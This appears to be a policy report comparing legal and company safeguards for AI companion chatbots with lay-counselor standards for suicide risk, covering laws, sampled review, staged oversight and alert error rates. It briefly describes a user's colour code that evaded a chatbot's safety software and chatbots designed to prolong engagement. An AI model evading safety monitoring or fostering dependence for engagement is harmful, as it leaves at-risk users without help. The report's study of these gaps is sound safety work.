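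Congress has not passed a law on AI companions. The House approved a children's online safety package in June 2026, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) describes its future as unclear. A Senate committee has since advanced four proposals of its own, covering chatbots and addictive design. Several senators have called the House package "toothless," according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

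The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has sought information from companies but has not set a standard. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of AI companions on children. In October 2026 it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents more generally, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

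The FTC may make state laws harder to follow. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement warning that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with state laws (Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*). The FTC seems unlikely to object to crisis-line messages, since they hide nothing from the user. It could be more likely to object to rules about what a chatbot may say about itself or its opinions.

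States are also using older laws. Eight of them sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT violated consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop the company from offering ChatGPT to minors at all (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). Courts can punish a company for past harm in such cases, but other companies can't learn from them what a safe AI companion must do until a court rules or the parties settle.

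### Data protection in Italy and the EU

Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind the AI companion Replika €5 million, partly for inadequate age checks, according to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026). The authority used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that covers companies that handle the personal data of people in the European Union. A company needs a lawful basis for using the data, must protect it, and must report serious breaches to the national authority. These duties begin when the company collects the data, whether or not the user is in distress.

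The EU's AI Act requires companies to make clear to people that they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. It prohibits AI that exploits a person's age or disability to distort their behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act specifically requires companies to refer a suicidal user to anyone.

### Stricter rules for minors in 2027

California's second companion law, Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). It requires companies to either determine users' ages or treat all users as minors.

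The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets out two levels of response to a suicidal child. The first is a clear referral to a crisis service. The second applies if the company determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat." The company must then notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless this could endanger the child, or give the child a streamlined way to connect directly with the 988 national crisis line or an equivalent, or do both. A company can therefore choose the direct connection without notifying a parent, although Lecher describes this as a duty to alert parents. If a company learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

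Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the AI companion from diagnosing or treating a child (unless it is a regulated medical device), flattering the child excessively, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. By default, a child can use it for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day.

Adam's Law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and repeals SB 243's special rules for minors, but most of its own rules don't start until July 1. For the six months in between, California companies will apparently have no duty under either law to remind a child to take a break. The general duty to refer suicidal users will continue.

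New York's new law takes effect on January 1. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) applies to almost any chatbot that holds an ongoing conversation, including many that the state's first law doesn't cover, but it protects only minors. It prohibits 12 kinds of behavior, including flattery, claims of human emotion and encouragement to keep secrets. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

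Two of its prohibitions conflict with good practice in lay counseling. The chatbot may not ask a minor unprompted questions about emotions that go beyond responding directly to the minor, or use what the minor said about their health in an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago. These rules make it harder for a chatbot to build a false friendship. But a lay counselor is supposed to ask about suicide again at the next session and notice when a client is getting worse. If a 15-year-old talks about wanting to die on Monday and asks for homework help on Wednesday, the chatbot apparently can't use Monday's conversation to check on her. California's law also turns off memory by default, but it makes an exception for information needed to keep the child safe.

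### What companies say they do

The main developers now do more than display a crisis-line number, though most of the added measures are for teenagers. In September 2025, OpenAI began routing some sensitive ChatGPT conversations to slower models that reason before they answer, and it introduced parental controls. If its software flags a possible risk of self-harm in a teenager's account that is linked to a parent's, a small team of trained people reviews the case and can alert the parents by email, text message or phone notification.

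OpenAI said in August 2025 that human reviewers could report an imminent threat of violence against others to the police, but that it was not referring self-harm cases to them, out of respect for users' privacy. A PM+ helper, by contrast, tells a supervisor about both kinds of risk.

Anthropic said in December 2025 that its software scans conversations with Claude for signs of suicide risk and displays a banner directing the user to a helpline. In November 2025, Character.AI ended open-ended chat for users under 18. PM+ also has an age limit, but its helpers connect young people with another service.

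In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was roughly 1.2 million people a week. Reviewing each person's case for ten minutes would take about 5,000 full-time staff. This may help explain why human review has concentrated on smaller groups, such as teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's.

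Companies have also published test scores. OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 gave the desired response in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of longer test conversations about these subjects, compared with 56% for an older model. Newer versions have since replaced all of these models.

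The companies wrote these tests and decided what counted as a good response. The scores also measure what the model writes once the danger appears in the conversation. They can't show how many suicidal users the detection software misses in ordinary use, how many other users it flags by mistake, or how many people get help afterward.

### Giving a number and handing a person over

Lawmakers and companies use "referral" for actions that demand very different things of a person in crisis. If a woman tells an AI companion that she has a plan to kill herself and it displays a crisis-line number, she has to leave the conversation, make the call, wait for an answer and explain everything again to a stranger. A button that places the call saves her one of those steps. In a handover, the first helper stays with her until someone else has answered and knows why she needs help.

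The California and New York laws now in force require companies only to give the number of a crisis line. The direct connection in Adam's Law is closer to a button that connects the child to the line, so a company could comply even if the child hung up before anyone answered. Notifying parents goes further in one respect, because a particular person should learn of the danger. But a parent may be asleep when the notice arrives, and the company may not know whether anyone has read it.

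The difference probably affects many users, since most crisis-line callers without other care didn't follow through on a referral to health care. Chatbot users referred to a hotline might follow through more often, because calling a hotline is easier than arranging health care. The referral counts that California will collect won't show whether they do.

### Compared with the requirements for lay helpers

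| | Lay helper programs | Laws in force in December 2026 | State laws starting in 2027, for minors | What companies have said they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role limits | A defined treatment or role, explained to the client | No AI therapy (Illinois); no posing as a licensed professional (California); disclosure that it is AI | No diagnosis or treatment (California); no simulated relationship (New York) | Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors |
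| Tested skills | Role plays that a rater scores | **Missing** | Risk assessment before release, with no pass mark (California) | Tests that the company designs and scores |
| Supervision | Regular review of real cases by someone who can correct the helper | **Missing** | Audits of company policies and practices (California) | Human review of some flagged conversations |
| Escalation | A named person to contact, a deadline, and a helper who stays with the client | A crisis-line referral (California and New York) | Notice to a parent or a direct connection to a crisis line (California) | Crisis-line messages; alerts to some parents |

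California's risk assessment comes closest to a skills test. Before releasing a new chatbot, a company must describe how it evaluated the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. But the company chooses the tests, and there is no minimum score. Under similar rules, a lay counselor could design her own role-play test, write up the results, and start seeing clients.

The audits are also a weak substitute for supervision. An independent auditor will check every two years whether a company has followed its policies, starting no later than January 2029 for products already on the market. A supervisor who met a counselor that rarely would have little chance of stopping a harmful habit. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, and they probably make many of the smaller apps people use specifically for companionship.

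## Which lay-helper standards could apply to AI companions?

Limits on the helper's role, lists of harmful behaviors and testing before use could apply to AI companions almost unchanged. Supervision would need a different form because no supervisor can follow millions of users, and so would escalation because an AI companion can't sit beside someone until help arrives. Standards that require lived experience or personal accountability can't apply at all. When people disagree about these standards, it is often because they disagree about what an AI companion is.

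### Clinician, lay helper, friend or product

The case for treating an AI companion as a clinician is that some people already use it as one and tell it things they tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide at 29. She had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, but had not told her therapist, her parents or her best friend. A therapist who heard the same things would have had a professional duty to respond to the danger.

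Users also depend on the company much as patients depend on a doctor, because they can't easily judge the quality of what they get. The law often deals with this kind of dependence through fiduciary duties, which oblige the stronger party to serve the weaker party's interests. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies the duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candor to companies that develop AI assistants. Loyalty restricts what a company may do when it has a conflict of interest. Care requires it to learn enough to make competent decisions, so a company whose users confide in its chatbot would presumably have to find out how this affects them.

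The clinician model requires skills that AI systems don't reliably have. In Herbener and colleagues' study, the chatbot reached the usual threshold for adequate therapy in fewer than half of its sessions. A company facing a clinician's liability might also make its chatbot refuse to discuss emotional subjects, and people with nobody else to talk to would lose an outlet.

The lay-helper model doesn't require a degree. Helpers have a limited role, pass a test of basic skills and have someone to call for help. Trials show that people who work this way can do a lot of good, but those trials tested the whole arrangement, so a company that adopts only the role plays can't assume it will get the same results.

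Most users probably want an AI companion to be more like a friend than a counselor. Someone who complains to a chatbot about her boss isn't a client, and she may resent being assessed like one. However, a company can change an AI companion's personality overnight, which it can't do to a human friend. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) takes its title from this power.

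*Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025) describes two studies of AI tools for peer supporters, including a simulated client and suggestions during a conversation. The tools could make peer supporters more confident, but they also exposed conflicts between what peer supporters do and what experts expect of them. The paper argues that AI should assist peer supporters, not replace them. If experts and peers disagree about good support, a company that treats its AI companion as a peer supporter still has no agreed standard of friendship to test it against.

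Under the consumer-product model, duties fall on the maker, as they do with a crib, so regulators don't have to decide what a chatbot is. The same rules could cover ChatGPT and Character.AI, and regulators already have ways to deal with a defect that recurs in every copy, such as safety tests, warnings and recalls. Adults would stay free to choose. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) similarly argues that responsibility should move from users to designers, platforms and regulators because people "do not know what they do not know." The model's weakness is that product law offers little guidance on conversation. An inspector can measure the gap between the bars of a crib, but can't test for harmful replies until someone defines them.

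The product and lay-helper models work best together. Product rules can make the company responsible for defects, using lay-helper standards to define what counts as one. A chatbot that lectures a suicidal user about sin would then be defective, just as a crib with widely spaced bars is. The clinician model's duty of loyalty is also worth adopting, because lay-helper standards weren't written for a helper whose maker may profit from longer conversations. The friend model is a poor basis for rules, but it's a useful reminder of what users would lose if every sad remark led to an assessment.

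### What professional bodies propose

Professional bodies mostly want AI to supplement human care. The American Psychological Association accepts it as an "adjunct, not substitute" to a relationship with a therapist. *First blueprint to make AI mental health tools safe for users* (Moss, 2025) sets out six principles published by the UK's National Counselling & Psychotherapy Society. Under these principles, AI support should be time-bound, supportive rather than directive, an addition to therapy, open about its limits, respectful of the user's autonomy, and backed by clear escalation to human help.

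The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's work group report, *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (2026), adds that a qualified human must keep final responsibility for clinical decisions. It also advises psychologists to evaluate a tool before adopting it, because a tool is much easier to decline than to remove.

Some of this closely matches lay counseling. PM+ is limited to five sessions, and its helpers learn to resist giving direct advice. The "adjunct" principle is weak because many people who confide in AI have no therapist for it to supplement. For them, the principle amounts to an instruction not to use AI, which they are unlikely to follow. Lay-helper standards are more useful here because programs wrote them for places where the helper may be the only care available.

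*A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots* (Haran, Thatikonda and colleagues, 2026) draws eight guidelines from 43 earlier studies, including setting boundaries, having safeguards and holding meaningful conversations. The researchers applied the list to Woebot and found that its maker told users it was unsuitable for crises but gave no statistics on how accurately it responded. They also had trouble judging qualities such as empathy and transparency.

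ENACT's early raters had the same trouble until the developers replaced labels with descriptions of behavior. Guidelines for AI should also describe behavior. Two reviewers can agree more quickly on whether a chatbot asked what the user had already tried than on whether it has meaningful conversations.

### Sorting the requirements

| Requirement for lay helpers | Does it carry over? | Form for an AI companion |
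|---|---|---|
| Limits on role | Yes | No diagnosis, no claim to be human or licensed, and a way to reach a person |
| Disqualifying behaviors | Yes | A list of harmful replies, with a maximum rate for each |
| Testing before use | Yes | Simulated conversations, run by someone independent of the company |
| Explaining confidentiality | In a different form | A plain statement of who may read the conversation and when |
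| Supervision | In a different form | Review of sampled conversations, and retesting after every change |
| Escalation | In a different form | A direct question, then a connection to a person |
| Lived experience | No | No invented personal history |
| Personal accountability | No | Responsibility rests with the company and named people in it |

Role limits are easiest to enforce in a narrow product. Utah lets a company called Legion use AI to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI can't start a drug or change a dose. It must pass the patient to a human clinician if it detects suicidality or signs of mania, or if the patient asks. The last condition is worth copying in AI companions, because users shouldn't have to be in crisis to reach a human.

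PM+ programs usually send people with signs of psychosis to another service before they begin. A general assistant like ChatGPT has no intake interview, so it may encounter those signs only partway through a conversation, if at all, and has to apply the limit then. If a user says the neighbors are sending him coded messages, the chatbot should stop helping him decode them, but keep talking and help him find care. Ending the conversation could also do harm. A psychologist in the Brown study had this concern about a chatbot that told a lonely client to talk to someone else.

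Companies will also get the boundaries wrong at first. In 2024, Utah made an agreement with ElizaChat, whose app is meant to improve teenage students' mental wellness. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*, the company must have a procedure for escalating severe cases to trusted adults, and it has 30 days to correct the problem if the app strays into conversations that legally require a therapist's license. A lay counselor's supervisor would usually catch a similar mistake within a week or two, and would have only one person to correct.

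ENACT's rule that nothing makes up for a harmful behavior suits AI at least as well as it suits people, because a high average score can hide a rare but dangerous reply. For AI, the list of harmful behaviors needs additions, such as reinforcing a delusion, claiming to have suffered as the user has, or talking the user out of seeing friends. Assessors can record whether a human helper lectures the client in a ten-minute role play, but an AI system that has millions of conversations will eventually produce almost every bad reply, so a standard that allowed none would ban every product. A sensible standard would instead set a maximum rate for each behavior, extremely low for encouraging suicide and higher for giving advice too early. ENACT puts interrupting a client and lecturing a suicidal one at the same level, and AI standards shouldn't copy that.

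Testing before use may be the simplest standard to apply to AI companions, because software can go through thousands of role plays without a human actor. The American Psychological Association recommends that independent auditors test any AI meant for mental health support before its release, though the recommendation as worded would not cover general assistants such as ChatGPT.

One suitable test is already open source. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes simulated users whose suicide risk ranges from none to immediate, some of whom reveal very little. Without the users who have no risk, a chatbot could pass by treating everyone as suicidal.

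### Supervision by sampling

A counselor's supervisor reviews the work of a few people and knows many of their cases. The nearest equivalent for an AI companion is having people with clinical training read a sample of its conversations. The American Psychological Association says human audits of a representative sample are the only scalable way to watch for widespread risks.

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues tried this in *Beyond Simulations* (2026), using 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Four of the six researchers work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI. A separate AI model screened the conversations for suicidal thoughts and self-harm and flagged 800. Ash's safety software had already caught 456 of them, so clinicians reviewed the other 344. They confirmed 80 cases that the software had missed. The chatbot had still given the user crisis resources in 77 of these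 cases, but not in the other three, which were all about self-harm.

Screening made the clinicians much more likely to find failures. If they had picked 344 conversations at random, they would have had about a 5% chance of finding even one of the three failures. But reviewers who see only what software flags will miss whatever it misses. One Ash user had invented a code of shapes and colors for suicidal thoughts, in which red meant "about to do it." The safety software didn't react when the user later wrote only in the code.

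Reviewers therefore need a random sample as well. Clinicians in the Ash study also judged 600 random conversations and found six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in all six. That is encouraging, but no failures in 600 conversations could still mean a true failure rate of up to 0.5%, or 5,000 in every million. The number of conversations reviewers read matters much more than the share, so a random sample of 600 gives about as much information on a product with 20 million conversations as on one with 20,000.

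Reviewers who sample single conversations also can't tell whether a user is improving over time. Supervisors of lay counselors follow clients from week to week and notice when someone isn't improving. To do anything similar, reviewers would have to sample users instead, with their consent, and read several conversations from each.

A supervisor can ask a counselor to stop interrupting without making her worse at assessing suicide risk, but correcting one behavior in an AI system can worsen another. When Chen and colleagues trained a small model on their judge's preferences, it became more empathetic but worse at handling crises. Companies should therefore repeat the whole test after each change, including changes to the instructions, memory or safety filters around a model. Transluce tested 77 versions that developers had released in just over two years, so an audit every two years would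 miss most of them.

Some of the reviewers should come from outside the company. In Malawi, clinics did better when outsiders checked on the local supervisor four times a year. Outside reviewers could check on a company's own team in the same way, if they choose the sample and the company has to respond to what they find.

### Oversight that loosens in stages

New lay counselors see one or two clients under close watch before they take on more. Utah is trying a similar approach with AI in medicine. In October 2026 it approved a system from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments, with physician review in three stages, as Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages:

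1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. In a stage covering 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample every week.

The pilot is for adults, lasts a year and excludes severe acne. The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments.

Legion's program for psychiatric drugs adds a condition that AI companions should copy. The AI moves to the next stage only if physicians agree with it often enough, no matter how many patients have used it. Physicians review the first 250 requests in advance and must agree with the AI on more than 98% of them, which allows at most four disagreements. They review the next 1,000 afterward and must agree on more than 99%. The program moves to monthly random samples only after the AI meets both thresholds.

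Approving every message from an AI companion in advance would make the conversation painfully slow, but clinicians could read every conversation with the first few hundred consenting adults on the day it takes place. If the rate of harmful replies stayed below the limit, the company could open the product to more users. Clinicians would then read all the flagged conversations and a random sample, which would start large and later shrink. A new model would go back to the first stage. A company that already has hundreds of millions of users could do this by giving each new version to a small group before everyone else.

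Introducing AI companions in stages has limits, and some of them are worse for emotional support. A physician can judge whether she would have prescribed the same cream, but experts and peer supporters may disagree about whether a kind reply was a good one. Early stages are also too small to reveal rare harms.

Who sets the stages also matters. In an April 2026 letter, Utah's medical licensing board called for suspending an earlier program in which AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. KPCW's *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program* (2026) reports that the board objected to learning of the program only once it was running. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). If companies and a friendly state office designed the stages for AI companions on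 their own, counselors, crisis workers and people who have been suicidal would have the same complaint.

### What can't carry over

A peer supporter's story gives a client hope because it's true. An AI companion that claims to have gotten through a first month without alcohol deceives the user about the experience that makes peer support work. It can share what people in recovery have written, as long as it makes clear that the experience is theirs, and it can help the user find a peer supporter. In the Pakistani trial, the app delivered the technique and a local mother supplied the experience, which is a better model than software that pretends to have the experience itself.

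Personal accountability doesn't carry over either. A counselor who breaks a confidence may lose her job, face a complaint and feel ashamed, and knowing this makes her careful. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy writes that an AI model can know every word a patient has said and "still have nothing at stake." A company can retrain or withdraw a model, but neither is a punishment.

A company also has more reason to hesitate before withdrawing a model than a program has before dismissing a harmful counselor. Dismissing the counselor doesn't affect the other counselors' clients, but withdrawing the model takes it away from everyone, including the people it was helping.

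People have to be accountable instead. Utah waives some licensing rules for Legion, but their agreement leaves the company liable if a patient is harmed. Companies could also name a senior clinician who signs off on each release and can delay it. That clinician would answer to a professional board and so risk discipline for approving an unsafe one.

### Scale, hours and profit

Three differences between AI companions and lay helpers should affect how strict the standards are.

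A lay counselor with a harmful habit may hurt dozens of people before a supervisor notices, but an AI model repeats its faults with everyone who uses it. A harmful reply in one of every 10,000 conversations would go unnoticed over most counselors' careers, but in a product with ten million conversations a day it would occur 1,000 times daily. Scale also helps, because one correction reaches every user at once, whereas a program has to retrain its counselors one by one. On balance, scale justifies much stricter limits on rare, serious harm than any program sets for people, and those limits are also easier to check in software.

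AI companions are available at all hours, which helps someone awake with suicidal thoughts at 3 a.m., when a lay counselor is asleep. But constant availability also removes the useful gap between sessions. In behavioral activation, clients do most of the work during that gap, and a person who can return to the chatbot every few minutes may never do it. The American Psychological Association warns that for people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder, a chatbot may feed the habit of seeking reassurance. Human backup also has to be available at all hours, because otherwise the AI companion runs unsupervised whenever the reviewers are off duty.

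A lay program generally aims to help clients get better and leave, and the Friendship Bench refers those who are still unwell after six sessions. The company behind an AI companion may want people to keep using it. The American Psychological Association compares the design of many chatbots to the "infinite scroll" of social media. Even Haran and colleagues, who warn against overreliance, recommend small talk and humor partly to keep users satisfied and engaged.

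A company's incentive to prolong conversations depends on how it makes money. A company that sells advertising gains from every extra minute, while one that charges a flat monthly fee gains only if the customer renews, and it must pay for the computing power that very long conversations use. In either case, the duty of loyalty suggests that teams shaping how a chatbot responds to distress should not have targets for time spent or messages sent.

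An AI companion could also have something like a sixth session. If a user has been hopeless for several weeks and nothing has changed, it could tell her so and suggest other help. It would have to remember her to do that, but the American Psychological Association wants developers to limit memory so that users don't come to believe in a continuous relationship. The best compromise is probably to keep a short safety record that the user can see, and drop the details that serve only to make the chatbot feel like a friend.

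### Why most alerts would be false

Escalation depends on software that can detect danger, and even accurate software gives many false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose a company screens 100,000 conversations, and the user is at risk of suicide in 1% of them. Software with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would correctly flag 900 of the 1,000 conversations with a risk, but would also flag 4,950 of the 99,000 without one.

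1. One percent of 100,000 is 1,000 conversations with a risk, which leaves 99,000 without one.
2. The software flags 90% of the 1,000, which gives 900 correct alerts and 100 missed users.
3. It wrongly flags 5% of the 99,000, which gives 4,950 false alerts.
4. Of 5,850 alerts in all, 900 are correct, or about 15%.

So more than five of every six alerts would be false, even though the software seems very accurate. That share depends heavily on the software's specificity and on how common the risk is.

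| At risk | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 95% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 1% | 90% | 99.2% | 900 | 792 | 53% |
| 0.15% | 90% | 95% | 135 | 4,993 | 3% |

Stamatis and colleagues measured the 99.2% in the middle row for their screening model, and 1% is the share of their random sample with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The model flagged 11 of the 600 conversations and was right about six, or 54.5%, close to what the table predicts. Those six were all the real cases in the sample, but with so few, the model's true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. The bottom row uses OpenAI's estimate of the share of ChatGPT users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week. That estimate counts users instead of conversations, so the row is only a rough guide to a general assistant.

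Whether 4,950 false alerts are acceptable depends on what each one triggers. A false alert that displays a helpline number briefly irritates the user, but if each alert sent the police, the company would be sending them to thousands of people who didn't need them. Human review would reduce the number of false alerts, but reviewing all 5,850 alerts at ten minutes each would take 975 hours. If the reviewers dismissed nine in ten of the false alerts and, by mistake, one in ten of the correct ones, 1,305 alerts would remain, and 62% of them would be correct. But 190 of the 1,000 people at risk would have been missed.

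Asking the person, as lay counselors do, is an easier way to sort the alerts. An AI companion could respond to an alert by asking the PM+ questions about suicidal thoughts and plans. Most of the 4,950 people could say no, and nobody else would have to read what they wrote. Some people at risk would also say no, so a denial shouldn't end the matter if the other signs are strong. Even so, asking is the part of the lay escalation rule that would help AI companions most, and current laws don't require it.

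### Privacy and who answers

Users of an AI companion need the same warning about the limits of confidentiality that lay counselors give clients, in the conversation itself and not only in a privacy policy. The warning could be two sentences long: "Trained staff may read some conversations to check that this service is safe. If you seem to be in serious danger, we may contact the person you chose."

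Some users will say less after reading that. Letting them opt out of routine review would respect their wishes, but the people who opted out might well be those with the most to hide, which would give reviewers an overly favorable picture. Removing names protects users less than it seems to because, as the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy points out, the details that make a case specific enough to analyze are often the ones that identify the person. The fairest arrangement may be to let users opt out of routine sampling but not of a response to imminent danger, and to forbid the company to use reviewed conversations for advertising.

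Someone also has to answer the alerts. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a system that lets adult users nominate another adult in advance, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, which the company aims to do in under an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up, with advice on how to respond but no transcript.

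This is close to WHO's rule that lay helpers tell both a supervisor and someone the client trusts. It protects privacy fairly well, and the user makes the choice while calm. People who had lived with suicidal thoughts asked for something like it in focus groups, according to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026).

The feature's weakness is that few people may have set it up. ChatGPT had never told NPR's reporter, her editor or several other users about it. When a producer asked about it, the chatbot first suggested she was thinking of another app. The feature didn't work in voice conversations, and OpenAI reported "good adoption" without giving figures. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide tend to believe they are a burden, so a chatbot may not persuade them to name anyone. Asking every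 new user for a contact, as a doctor's office does, would avoid having to ask during a crisis.

An hour is also a long time for someone with a suicide plan and the means to carry it out. WHO's helpers call for help immediately and stay with the person. An AI companion can keep talking during that hour, but it can't take away someone's pills. For the most urgent cases, a live connection to a crisis line with enough staff to answer is better than a message to a friend who may be asleep.

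Police should be the last resort for suicidal users, though pressure on companies to call them is growing. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company gave no baseline, so outsiders can't tell whether that is too many or too few.

In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI over a school shooting in the town of Tumbler Ridge. The province alleges that the company had flagged the shooter's account months earlier and chose not to tell the police (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). No court has yet applied a duty to warn to an AI company. If one does, companies will have a strong reason to report anyone who might be dangerous, and at the error rates in the worked example, most of the people they report won't be dangerous. A court or legislature that creates such a duty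 should therefore limit it to cases in which a trained person has reviewed the conversation and found a specific, imminent threat.

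## What evidence would show that a standard makes an AI companion safer?

The strongest evidence would be a trial in which people who use an AI companion that meets the standard come to less harm than people who use one that doesn't. Nobody appears to have run such a trial. Most evidence concerns what chatbots write in tests, which matters only if it predicts what happens to users. Research on human helpers has found mixed results on whether performance in tests predicts outcomes for the people they help.

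### Four levels of evidence

Trainers of human therapists already rank tests by how close they come to real work. *Competency-based pre-service education for clinical psychology training in low- and middle-income countries* describes how Makerere University in Uganda plans to do this. Multiple-choice questions test what students know, written cases test whether they can apply it, role plays test their skills, and ratings of treatment sessions test what they do with real patients.

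For AI companions, it makes sense to combine the two written tests and add a level for what happens to users.

| Level | Human helper | AI companion | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Written exam | Questions about warning signs and good practice | Whether the helper acts on the knowledge |
| Performance in role play | Conversation with an actor | Conversation with a simulated user | Whether real conversations go the same way |
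| Performance in real conversations | Rated recordings of sessions | Rated sample of users' conversations | Whether the person was better off |
| Effects on users | Clients' symptoms, crises and deaths | The same, for users | Which safeguard was responsible |

Evidence at one level supports a claim about the next only if the two are linked. *Therapist competence, therapy quality, and therapist training* defines competence as having the knowledge and skill to get the results a treatment should produce. By this definition, a competent therapist gets good results, but researchers still have to show that the people who pass a particular test are competent in this sense.

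### From knowledge to skill

Cooper, Doll and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing Therapist Competence*, compared a 22-question online test of applied knowledge with three eight-minute role plays in which a colleague played the patient. They studied 93 therapists at various stages of training in a cognitive behavioral treatment for eating disorders. As in ENACT, good technique couldn't make up for harmful behavior, so a therapist who carried out the procedure well but was critical or insensitive could not score as competent.

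Of the therapists who passed the online test, 77% were also competent in the role plays. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the online test could sometimes replace role plays, which take far more time. The online test is a reasonable way to check whether a course worked on average, but a poor way to decide who may see patients, because nearly a quarter of those who passed it were not yet competent in the role plays.

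Knowledge tests are probably even less useful for AI. A large language model has learned from a lot of text about depression and suicide, so it should do well on an exam. But in Peart and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 responded much worse to worrying remarks scattered through a conversation than to the same remarks in one message, though it presumably knew as much about depression in both cases.

### From skill to outcomes

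In *Scaling up quality-assured psychotherapy*, Singla, Puerto Nino and colleagues (2023) gave a multiple-choice test and standardized role plays to 45 of the people who delivered treatment in SUMMIT. Role-play scores were associated with patients' anxiety (p = 0.01) and less clearly with their depression (p = 0.08). The researchers concluded that demonstrated skill predicts outcomes better than knowledge does. Their abstract gives figures only for the role plays and doesn't specify whether the positive coefficients refer to improvement or to remaining symptoms, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge from it.

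The main SUMMIT results make the link look weaker. Specialists scored higher than nonspecialists in the role plays, yet their patients' depression scores were only 0.36 points better on a 30-point scale. The nonspecialists followed the manual more closely in real sessions, but Singla and colleagues found no correlation between fidelity to the manual and patients' symptoms. This is surprising because a helper's work with real patients should predict their recovery better than her work with an actor.

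Studies of professional therapists are just as inconsistent. Bergvall, Linde and colleagues (2024), in *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, tested 29 therapists at two Stockholm clinics in role plays, and 76% reached the threshold for competence. Patients improved a great deal on average, but neither the therapist's role-play score nor their adherence to the treatment's principles predicted how much a patient improved. Only 23 of the therapists treated patients in the study, too few to reliably find a link or rule one out.

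Bergvall and colleagues also summarize earlier reviews, which found correlations between competence and outcome of 0.03 to 0.17 across different kinds of therapy. For cognitive behavioral therapy for depression, the correlation was 0.38, which would mean that competence accounts for about 14% of the differences in patients' outcomes. The evidence on fidelity is weaker. *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis*, which covers therapy for children and adolescents, reports a correlation between fidelity and outcome of 0.096, or less than 1% of the differences.

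It is also uncertain how well role plays predict what therapists do with real patients. Most of the therapists in Cooper's study thought their role plays resembled their usual work at least moderately. But Bergvall and colleagues found only two studies that compared competence in role plays and real sessions, with 88 and 14 cases, and the association was weak in both. There is even less evidence for lay counselors. Hemmo and colleagues think that more competent helpers probably get better results, but in their study they tested only whether the assessments were acceptable and useful.

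### How a narrow range of scores can hide a link

In SUMMIT, only people who had proved competent could treat patients, and those whose scores fell too low got more training, so the trial had no incompetent helpers to compare with the others. Similarly, a pool that hires only strong swimmers as lifeguards may find that the fastest save no more lives than the slowest, but that wouldn't justify hiring people who can't swim.

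This kind of selection can greatly weaken a correlation. Suppose that competence and outcomes correlate at 0.38 among everyone who applies to a program. If selection and training halve the spread of competence scores, the correlation falls to about 0.20 among the helpers who remain. Researchers would then need about 190 helpers, rather than about 50, to have a good chance of detecting it. SUMMIT had 67 helpers, and the Stockholm study had 23.

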